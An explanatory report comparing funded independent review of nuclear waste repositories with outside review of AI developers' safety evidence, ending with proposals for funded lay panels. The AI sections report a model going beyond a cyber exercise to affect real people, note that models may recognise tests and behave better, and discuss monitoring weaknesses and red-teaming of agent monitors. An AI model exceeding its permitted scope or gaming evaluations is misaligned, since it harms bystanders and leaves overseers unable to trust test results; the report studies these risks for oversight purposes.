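| Who receives the money | Who pays | Who picks the experts | Yearly sum | Forbidden uses | Access to data | Route into the decision | Why funding ended or continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish municipalities | Waste fund | The municipality, for approved purposes | Up to SEK 10 million each | Court permit proceedings, some licence opinions | SKB's site results and application | Veto, comments to SSM | Continues under the 2024 law |
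| Swedish environmental groups | Waste fund, later the state budget | The groups | Up to SEK 3.5 million in total | Work on other countries' repositories | SKB's application and test reports | Court hearing, comments to SSM | Ended in 2023, when the government considered siting settled |
| State of Nevada | Waste fund, through Congress | The state | About $5 million in the early 1990s | Lobbying, lawsuits, coalition building | DOE's studies, own tests | Veto that Congress could override, licensing objections | Ended when Congress stopped funding the project |
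| Nye County, Nevada | Waste fund and DOE grants | The county | About $2–4 million for oversight | Same as Nevada | Own boreholes, with DOE's permission | Data for DOE, licensing objections | Ended with the project |
| New Mexico's review group, EEG | DOE | EEG, with permanent staff | About $1.5–2 million in its last years | None known | DOE's documents, own monitoring | Published advice | Ended in 2004 after DOE cut the budget |
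| Committee at Bure, France | The state and waste producers | The committee, by tender | Unclear | Unclear | Andra's documents | Questions to Andra, Parliament and the regulator | Continues |
| South Bruce, Canada | NWMO | The municipality, within a plan NWMO approves | Unclear | Work outside the agreed plan | NWMO's reports, some of them late | Local vote on hosting | Ended when NWMO chose the other site |
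| Ignace, Canada | NWMO | The township | About C$1.3 million until 2031, for all participation | Opposing the project | Drafts, mostly without technical appendices | Comments to NWMO and the authorities | Continues, but shrinks sharply |
| British partnerships | NWS | Learned societies can supply experts in disputes | Unclear | Unclear | NWS's studies, before deep drilling | Advice to councils, test of public support | Continues during the search for a site |

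More funding did not reliably lead to better results. Sweden's environmental groups together could receive only about a third as much as a single municipality, yet they helped bring the copper canister's weaknesses before a court. Nevada received far more, but the project there stopped before a licensing board could hear the state's objections in full.

The comparative research consists mostly of case studies. It does not match funded communities with similar unfunded ones, so any claim about what the money achieved depends on ruling out other explanations.

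### Finding problems that others had missed

A funded reviewer deserves credit for a discovery if nobody else had raised the problem, other experts later accepted it, and it mattered for safety. Few cases meet all three conditions.

The best example of effective funded review may be the discovery of pressurised brine near WIPP in New Mexico, which DOE hit during extra investigations that EEG had wanted. EEG was not solely responsible, because DOE agreed to the work only after the state's attorney general sued. A strong regulator, which WIPP lacked at the time, might have asked for the same borehole.

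Other findings are less clear-cut. A panel convened by Sandia had warned about WIPP's single-walled transport container before EEG took up the issue. In South Bruce, GHD noticed that NWMO's draft contradicted NWMO's own borehole study, but the faults may be harmless. University researchers produced the Swedish evidence against copper, and reviewers working for SSM pointed out the problem of slow cracks.

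The Swedish municipalities are the main counterexample. They drew on the waste fund for some 25 years, but no municipal consultant is known to have found an error in the safety case. CARL, a research project that compared public involvement in Belgium, Slovenia, Sweden and the United Kingdom, suggests a reason. It distinguishes "separation", in which experts handle technical questions and the community handles social ones, from "integration", in which both groups deal with both. Because Sweden mostly practised separation, its municipalities were unlikely to find technical errors however much funding they had. They had no part in developing SKB's research programme, and the repository's design was outside the scope of local involvement.

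Funded critics can also prolong debate over a doubtful objection, as MKG probably did with the claim that copper corrodes in oxygen-free water. In the IAEA's *Integrated Review Service for Radioactive Waste and Spent Fuel Management* (2023), eight international experts called SKB's development of the Swedish design a good practice. But they were assessing Sweden's national programme, not trying to settle the corrosion dispute, so their praise is weak evidence that the critics were wrong about the canister.

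Lay participants may be better placed than regulators to ask whether a facility is needed. *Contribution of the local communities to safety and radiation protection* (Baudé and Hériard Dubreuil, 2009) compared four siting processes, including one for ordinary industrial waste in the French region of Midi-Pyrénées. A regional forum there, with about 114,000 euros a year, paid outside consultants to help assess how much waste the region produced and would produce. It did this before considering any particular project, so its members could question whether the region needed a repository at all. A regulator that receives a finished application usually starts much later.

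### Changing decisions and designs

The clearest design change was to WIPP's transport container, which DOE replaced with one that had double containment, as EEG had recommended. But the NRC's rules and New Mexico's politicians were also obstacles to the first version, and EEG supplied an argument that people with more power could use.

The effect of Nevada's review is easy to overstate. The state spent tens of millions of dollars on oversight and the repository was never built, but the Obama administration did not stop the project because of a ruling on the state's technical objections. The state's influence on DOE's earlier plans is also hard to isolate. Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* reports that in November 1989 DOE announced it would essentially start over and open its technical studies to close outside scrutiny. But DOE had other critics, and in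 July 1990 a board of the National Research Council published a strong critique of its programme.

Formal power explains much of the difference in how effective funded reviews were. Sweden's environmental groups had no veto, but the court heard both sides, and its opinion led SKB to do more work on copper. The committee at Bure had no veto or comparable hearing, and there is no clear sign that its studies changed the repository's physical design.

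Belgium gave local people a more direct role. The waste agency, NIRAS/ONDRAF, set up partnerships with interested municipalities to find a site for low- and intermediate-level waste. Baudé and Hériard Dubreuil report that each partnership received about 250,000 euros a year, plus a single payment of 150,000 euros for its project proposal and socio-economic studies. The partnerships also had money for outside experts and could decide how to spend their funds. A partnership had to approve its integrated project, including the technical design and arrangements for monitoring safety and health, before the municipal council could vote on it.

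CARL's researchers concluded that this gave volunteer communities more say over the design than Swedish hosts had. They also noted that the agency carried out all the technical and safety research and could veto anything it considered infeasible. The comparison is not quite fair to Sweden, because Swedish hosts were dealing with spent fuel, which is more dangerous and probably leaves less room for local preferences.

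Reviewers who start late can still improve the documents, but they have less influence over what the implementer measures or builds. The Belgian partnerships and EEG started work while the design could still change. GHD, however, arrived in South Bruce after NWMO had planned its geological work, and Ignace hired its current reviewers after promising to support the project.

A municipality can also change the process without finding a technical fault. According to CARL, Oskarshamn persuaded the Swedish government to amend the siting process. That may have been an effect of funded participation, but it was not an effect of independent technical review.

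### Trust and acceptance

People who think that funding builds acceptance can point to Östhammar, whose council accepted the repository on 13 October 2020. Earlier that year, 82 per cent of respondents to the municipality's annual poll supported SKB's plans, according to the UK government's *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*.

Berggren and Persson call independent funding a key factor in the municipalities' involvement. They also list the veto, local experience of nuclear operations, the credibility of Swedish authorities, clear roles and a step-by-step process. A poll in one municipality cannot show how much each factor mattered.

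Östhammar seems to have been willing from the start. When SKB proposed a feasibility study in 1995, the council took four weeks to agree, as Elam and Sundqvist report, while Oskarshamn took 17 months. The government had only just begun to offer the municipalities money, so Östhammar cannot have spent years learning with public funding before it agreed. By contrast, two northern municipalities without nuclear plants had accepted earlier studies, and their residents voted against continuing.

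CARL also found that no voluntary process in the countries it studied had persuaded a community without nuclear facilities to take part all the way through. The National Academies' *Examples of Stakeholder Input in Repository Development* reports that Finland, too, narrowed its search to two sites that already had such facilities. Residents of these places often know people in the industry and have seen it operate without a major accident. Many already have waste stored nearby, so refusing a repository would not necessarily get rid of it. CARL describes their usual attitude as "pragmatic acceptance" rather than enthusiasm.

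SKB also worked hard to win local support. Members of Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management who visited Forsmark in September 2026 wrote, in an account reposted by nuclear-news (2026), that SKB had paid for detailed socio-economic surveys to identify interests it shared with residents. It also signed contracts promising SEK 2 billion for activities of mutual interest in Östhammar and Oskarshamn, far more than the payments for review. Three quarters of that money was for the municipality it did not choose for the repository.

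Several communities had money for participation and still rejected a nuclear waste site or remained divided over it. In Belgium, the town council vetoed the Fleurus-Farciennes site in 2006. Nevada's government stayed opposed for decades, and South Bruce was almost evenly split despite largely favourable reviews. These outcomes are evidence that funding does not reliably produce acceptance, but they do not mean that the review failed, since a council can use good advice to reach an informed refusal.

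The surveys are also inconclusive. CARL reports that 37 per cent of people trusted their national waste organisation in Slovenia, 33 per cent in Belgium and 20 per cent in the United Kingdom. Belgium's partnerships evidently did not create majority trust nationwide, but they involved too few communities to be expected to. CARL also reports that people often trusted individual staff members while doubting the organisation.

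In an American survey, support for a repository rose more when the plans included a nuclear safety research laboratory than when they included large financial incentives, according to the US Department of Energy's *Public Preferences Related to Consent Based Siting* (2013). A laboratory is not an independent reviewer, but the result suggests that people do not see money as the only possible benefit.

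In testimony to Congress, Kasperson (2011) cited a study by the psychologist Paul Slovic of which actions would strengthen trust in a nuclear plant. Of the many he studied, the only one with even a moderate effect was an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Most funded reviewers can only comment. If the finding applies to repositories, paying for experts will build less trust than giving local people the power to act on what the experts find.

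### Money that stops before the questions do

Several funders have stopped paying at a legal milestone. Funding ended for the Swedish municipalities' reviews when the government approved the repository, and for Nye County's fieldwork when Congress approved Yucca Mountain.

It would make more sense to link funding to the remaining reviews than to the date of a licence, because a government's approval does not show that the technical questions have been answered. However, CARL points out that public participation can reasonably decline as the waste goes underground, since a repository is meant to separate waste from society. It also warns that new debate can unnecessarily reopen sound decisions.

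Stopping and restarting funding is also wasteful, because experienced people leave. According to CARL, a group then loses working relationships as well as knowledge. The Swedish municipalities handled these departures fairly well by helping new members through the intensive learning at the start.

Two organisations in Baudé and Hériard Dubreuil's comparison planned for the longer term. In 2004 the partnership in Dessel, Belgium, asked for a permanent, independent body to follow the waste and preserve local expertise. The French industrial waste forum continued after its repository received a licence, partly by taking on other problems such as asbestos. A small town might not have enough work for a repository specialist every year, but several host communities could share one.

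### Councils that learn but still defer

Another weakness was that Östhammar's council voted while SSM was still reviewing the results of SKB's 20-year copper test at Äspö. The council could have had SSM's answer by waiting five months. MKG objected in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that the scientific controversy remained unresolved.

A council can often sensibly defer to a regulator. It does not need its own corrosion laboratory if it has good reason to trust the state's. But if it plans to rely on the regulator, it should at least wait for the regulator to finish before deciding, unless the remaining question could not affect its decision.

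Some choices that look technical also involve values that a council can judge for itself. CARL's researchers give the example of SKB, which decided on its own to accept suitable rock instead of seeking the best rock. This made it easier to choose a willing community, but how much safety, if any, to give up for local consent is a question of values. Oskarshamn's safety group had already raised the issue with SKB in 2003.

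People who have spent years studying a repository may stop thinking like their neighbours, so competent participation can conflict with fair representation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Partnering for Long-term Management of Radioactive Waste* (2020) credits partnerships with balancing the two. MONA, one of the Belgian partnerships, commissioned opinion polls to check that it still reflected local views.

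### When the experts disagree

Paying for a second opinion assumes that lay people can make use of two experts who contradict each other. A jury study gives some reason to doubt this. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) used a murder trial and found that an opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better at distinguishing valid research from flawed research. Levett also tested several improvements to the format, which showed some promise but needed more study.

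A related experiment gave jurors a written trial transcript and varied the quality of the defence expert's research. In some versions the prosecution had no expert, in others it had a standard one, and in the rest it had one who criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not the defence expert's research was valid. Even a direct explanation of the methods did not lead jurors to take the research's validity into account.

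If councillors reacted in the same way, funded critics could make them distrust good evidence as well as bad. Councillors would then be more likely to delay or refuse, even when the implementer was right. Prior opinions may worsen this, since Kasperson notes that people interpret information to support what they already believe.

Unlike a jury, a council can study the subject for years, question the experts repeatedly, ask for new measurements and get the underlying documents. Bellona, an environmental organisation, argues that independent assessment requires the full project documentation, including the engineering solutions critical to safety, and not only an abridged environmental statement. In Sweden this documentation became public when SKB applied in 2011.

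The dispute over copper did not stop Östhammar from reaching a decision, probably because the municipality trusted the regulator, SSM, to judge who was right. A council that relies on the regulator in this way does not have to choose between experts, but its decision is only as sound as the regulator's. Critics are still useful if they can make the regulator answer specific objections in public, as in the forums that Berggren and Persson favoured.

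A council could also use the Swedish court's approach and ask its advisers whether the remaining uncertainty is large enough that the risk could exceed the legal limit. The council would then not have to decide which corrosion scientists are right.

A new measurement can sometimes settle a dispute. DOE's drilling, for example, settled whether groundwater was dissolving the salt near WIPP. The copper dispute has been harder to end, but Scully and Hicks named a test for slow-growing cracks that SKB had not carried out. A councillor does not need to know how to run the test to ask whether SKB has since done it.

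## Who reviews AI developers' safety evidence today

AI developers mostly decide which outsiders may examine the safety evidence for their own models. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but found the report far too weak to rule it out.

### Tests, risk reports and safety cases

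In June 2026, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had tried could complete. METR wanted to set an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but the tasks were not hard enough. It concluded, partly from trends in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

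Other tests look for misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developer and users did not intend. Testers can examine the actual model, which is a big advantage over repositories, where nobody can run an experiment for 100,000 years. But a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere, a problem that does not arise when measuring how copper corrodes.

A risk report uses test results and other evidence to describe how a developer's models could cause severe harm, how likely this is and what the developer does to prevent it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers chemical and biological weapons and the automation of research and development (R&D). By then Anthropic had raised its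 rating for misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

A safety case for an AI model, like one for a repository, is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The misalignment section of Anthropic's report comes close to this, with eight numbered claims and the evidence for each. Most of the claims work rather like a repository's barriers, because a catastrophe would generally require three failures together:

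- a model has harmful aims;
- it is able to pursue them without anyone noticing;
- monitoring and other safeguards do not stop it.

Anthropic argues that each of these is more or less unlikely. For example, it considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, unknown misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. If the models behaved well because they recognised the tests, more than one kind of evidence could be misleading at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

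The biggest difference from a repository's safety case is that SKB calculates a dose and compares it with a legal limit, while Anthropic's section concludes with the word "low", and no legal limit defines how low is low enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

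AI reviewers also have much less time. The Swedish government took more than ten years to decide on SKB's application, and the canister hardly changed in the meantime. Anthropic's report covers the period up to 15 July 2026, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared 97 days later, on 20 October. By then METR had already evaluated a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, according to METR's *Updates*. A slow, thorough review may therefore describe models the developer has already replaced.

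### METR's review of the misalignment section

METR's only source for this review was the internal version of Anthropic's report. METR could read passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, but it did not use the wider access that Anthropic announced five days before the review came out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. They call the review "relatively lightweight".

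METR's best guess was that Anthropic had rated the risk correctly, mainly because it judged that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It relied less on the other two barriers, which were how well Anthropic had trained the models and whether it could reliably stop them. Limited capability is an uncomfortable barrier to depend on, because developers are working as fast as they can to make their models more capable.

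Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is a more serious criticism than a complaint about missing data, because a method that nearly always finds low risk provides little evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method gives the answer "low" in 95 of 100 cases where the risk really is low, but also in 80 of 100 cases where it is high. Then the answer "low" improves the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only:

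95 ÷ 80 ≈ 1.2

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed a different section of Anthropic's previous report, the one about models that automate R&D (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for anyone to learn much about the overall risk from the results. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

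METR's review resembles GHD's work in South Bruce, which also criticised the evidence but accepted the conclusion. METR was harsher, and it could also rely on its own tests. Anthropic planned to revise its public report in response. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers can see what it thought before the revision. South Bruce's residents had no record of what GHD changed after meeting NWMO.

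### Readers who have only the public text

The October review also shows that redaction can mislead readers. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report, and after reading them METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of monitoring, one of the three barriers. Readers can learn from METR's review that their view was too favourable, but not by how much.

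METR met the same problem on a larger scale when it gained more access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

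That list is useful, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra had argued in September that outsiders should have to assume only that evaluators are not lying, and should be able to read the evidence and disagree with their conclusions. Publishing the evidence would also let people tell good evaluators from lenient ones, which matters when the company under review decides whom to let in.

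Developers have a better reason for secrecy than SKB has for hiding corrosion data. Details of how a safeguard fails could help someone get around it, and details of training could help a competitor. Attackers can also target reviewers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

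Readers can still learn a good deal from the public text. Most press coverage of the August report was about the new misalignment rating, but The Next Web's reporter found something worse in the section on weapons. For months, Anthropic had left its filters against biological weapons switched off for contractors, who had 133 million chats with its models in that time. Finding this took patience with a long document more than training in AI, although judging the danger would presumably take a specialist.

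### Reviewers inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic gives the team's six members equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up the right to block publication altogether, which it had held over the earlier review.

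The new access soon made a difference. In early November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a capability level meant to signal that greater danger is approaching. A developer has reason to avoid such a finding, and an outsider could hardly reach it from a published report.

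Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

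- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that they will examine whether models try to undermine the means by which people align and control them, during training, in tests and in use inside the company.
- Transluce has staff there for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests pick up behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

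In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the actual programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of the promise. A narrow scope can be useful, because six people with a precise question may learn more in four months than they would by exploring a large company without one. But a serious problem may lie outside that question, and assessors with a fixed scope may not be free to investigate it.

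Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds information from its assessors, Apollo can at least warn readers that its conclusions are incomplete. Ignace's reviewers have no obvious equivalent right, because NWMO's drafts and the township's notes on them are confidential.

The reviewers who did best on nuclear waste often collected their own data, and METR has done similar work. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Later that year, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. The reviewers found new weaknesses at both companies. Developers can reproduce and fix weaknesses found this way, so the findings depend less on anyone's opinion of a written argument.

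### Government testers and the promised auditors

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models, often before their release. It can publish findings that embarrass a developer or itself. In one exercise, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report about this on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

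AISI can also compare models over time. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. That supports METR's doubts about relying on monitoring as a safeguard. But AISI has less power than SSM, which must approve each safety report before SKB can go ahead. AISI can test a model before release only if the developer provides it.

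The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) is a voluntary agreement from September 2026 in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed it, and OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, according to Mowshowitz. Because the pledge covers evaluators as well as auditors, a company may be able to meet it with reviewers it picked itself.

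| Reviewer | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Less than METR has | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR's donors for METR, unclear for the others | Within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
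| AISI | The British government | British taxpayers | Models that developers provide | AISI publishes its own reports |
| Auditors or evaluators under the accord | Presumably each company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Independent money, but access by invitation

METR's funding is unusually independent for this field. It comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, and METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of leading developers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. By comparison, New Mexico's EEG received at most about $2 million a year, from the department it was reviewing.

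Developers give METR large amounts of free computing on their models, which would otherwise be a major expense. AISI is one of its donors, and the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees advanced models, pays it for technical advice. These ties don't give Anthropic or OpenAI the power that DOE had over EEG, because neither company could close METR by cutting its budget.

Developers could, however, stop giving the reviewer access. In Canada, NWMO pays for the review and the municipality picks the reviewers, while Anthropic picks its own reviewer and somebody else pays. Both arrangements leave the organisation under review with some control. A well-funded reviewer can keep testing released models without a developer's help, but METR learned of the weak monitoring from a document that Anthropic chose to share.

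All these reviewers answer to a developer, a government, donors or their own boards. We found no citizens' assembly, local authority or other lay body that had money to commission its own review of an AI model.

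## Whether lay overseers of AI could be funded in the same way

On the assumptions below, a lay panel with its own expert reviewers would cost a large AI developer about $9 million a year, or roughly 0.011% of Anthropic's current yearly revenue. But the panel would have no power comparable to the municipal veto, and no right to see a developer's evidence, unless lawmakers gave it one.

### What people have proposed

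Most published proposals would pay professional evaluators, not citizens. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, that gives:

- 0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million
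- 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, so a company could not reward a lenient assessor with more work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money. This could get the fund started quickly, but companies would join voluntarily and could leave.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a compulsory levy instead. They compare it to the fees that drug companies pay towards the US government's review of their clinical trials. AI companies would pay in advance, and a separate fund administrator would assign and pay licensed reviewers. The money would also cover training, new test methods, public reporting and a reserve for repeating tests. Neither the companies nor the original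 reviewer could block a repeat test. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, and evaluators would gain from the levy.

Both proposals respond to the problem of letting companies choose who evaluates them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

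American lawmakers have begun to regulate the reviewers of AI. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers, but it does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. None of the eight enacted or proposed measures that Kalkar and colleagues list appears to give a lay body its own funding.

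*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) offers an argument for funding lay overseers of AI in this way. It describes dependence on sponsors as the major weakness of citizens' assemblies. Sponsors and organising committees select the experts and set the priorities, and assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions they receive. A panel that hired its own experts would have more freedom. However, nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for such a panel on AI, or for public grants to groups that intervene in AI cases. The best working model for the grants is in electricity and gas regulation.

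### How California pays groups that intervene

The California Public Utilities Commission uses court-like proceedings to decide how much utilities may charge. A utility submits evidence, other parties challenge it, and the commission must base its decision on the record. Utilities can charge customers for the cost of their lawyers and experts, so consumer groups would have far less to spend without help. California therefore pays some of these groups, known as intervenors. Thirteen states have active programmes of this kind, according to *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026).

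The law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code* (2025), sets two main tests. The group must make a "substantial contribution" to the commission's decision, and taking part without payment must cause it significant financial hardship. A group gives notice of its claim within 30 days of the first conference in the case, keeps timesheets, and submits the claim within 60 days of the decision. A judge at the commission then checks what the group contributed, and can cut hours that duplicated another party's work or reduce hourly rates that look too high.

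There is no cap on what a group can receive. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Requirements for Awards of Compensation* explains that the utility pays and may raise its rates to recover the money. The largest recipient is The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group. A newspaper report on TURN's website says the group requested $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and won $24.8 million. Its 12 lawyers and five policy analysts work on about 100 proceedings in a typical year.

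Payment is slow. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) listed 137 pending claims on 24 August. The largest was for about $2.8 million, and the oldest dated from January 2023. The commission is supposed to decide within 75 days, but a state audit found that it had done so for only 6 per cent of claims between 2008 and 2012. One frequent participant told Westbrook and colleagues that it waited about 30 months on average from the opening of a case to payment. Some groups borrow at 9 or 10 per cent in the meantime. Borrowing $100,000 for the full 30 months at 9 per cent would cost, in simple interest:

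$100,000 × 0.09 × 2.5 = $22,500

The commission pays interest on overdue awards, but at a much lower rate.

Michigan avoids most of this by awarding grants in advance, up to $2.1 million a year in total. An independent board chooses the recipients, and its members cannot have recent financial ties to utilities. A group can claim up to 85 per cent of its budget as it spends the money, and gets the rest after the board approves its final report. In one case, two funded groups helped reduce a proposed 13.9 per cent rise in household electricity rates to 6.38 per cent. The board's estimates of total savings are less reliable, since it lists the same $124 million beside two different recipients.

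For AI, Michigan's method looks better than California's. In 2011 AT&T abandoned its takeover of T-Mobile before the California commission had decided whether to approve it. The commission paid the intervenors anyway, but a court later ruled that they could be paid only for contributions to rulings the commission had issued. An AI developer can similarly withdraw or replace a model halfway through a review. Reviewers whose pay depended on influencing a final decision might then get nothing for good work.

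### Who would take the council's place

A repository has a host municipality because the waste stays in one place. A town with a data centre hosts only the building, and the people a model might harm could live anywhere. The town can reasonably ask for money to study noise, water and electricity use, but its consent to the building is little evidence that the model inside is safe.

A public body that wants to use AI is a closer match to a host municipality. A hospital or a benefits agency serves people who depend on it, and it can refuse to buy a system, which gives it something like a veto over local use. But it may not be able to get evidence about the system. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its own algorithm. When state auditors asked for the data, the agency failed to supply credible and complete records in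 time. Money for consultants would not have fixed this if the company still controlled the records.

No single agency can refuse, on everyone's behalf, an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. For such risks, the natural substitute for the municipal council is a state or national panel of ordinary citizens, drawn by lot and serving for perhaps two years. It would represent the exposed public better than any one town could, but it would have less authority than a council because it would be unelected.

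The panel's influence would depend on whether it had a decision to take part in. Funded intervenors matter in California because the commission has to make a decision and give reasons for it. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. A draft bill in Congress might give the panel an opening. Under the bill, licensed verifiers would report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill. A lay panel could submit its own evidence to CAISI or the court, much as Sweden's environmental groups did over the copper canister.

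Without such a law, a developer could promise to answer the panel's questions in writing before it releases a model, and a government could take the answers into account when buying AI. This might improve the evidence, but the developer could still release the model over the panel's objections.

### Money and secrets

The polluter-pays principle behind the waste fund carries over easily to AI. A levy on AI companies could be a share of their revenue or computing spending. It should probably be progressive, because $9 million would be 9 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $100 million.

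A lay panel would need funding fixed for several years, from a body that neither develops AI nor decides on its release. New Mexico's EEG closed after the department it reviewed cut its budget, and Congress stopped Nevada's money in some years. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content on Meta's platforms. The trust protects the current budget, but the board still depends on Meta to add more, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. A legal duty to pay would protect a panel's funding better than a company's goodwill.

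Confidential evidence is harder to handle. The panel's five reviewers could pass security checks, sign confidentiality agreements and read the material in a setting that prevents copying. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes over access. They also propose that reviewers be free to conclude that they have too little evidence, so a developer could not improve its result by withholding documents.

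The lay members would still have to trust their staff, much as readers of METR's redacted reviews have to trust METR. To reduce this problem, a few members could read the secret material under the same rules as the reviewers. They could not check the technical analysis, but they could tell the other members whether the summary left out something important. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, so their access should be limited to evidence that the panel's conclusion depends on.

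### Experts without ties

The committee at Bure struggled to find experts with no ties to the French nuclear industry. AI has the same problem, possibly in a worse form. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many of the people who understand the most advanced models hold shares in the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Evaluators and developers also often know one another and tend to think about the risks in similar ways.

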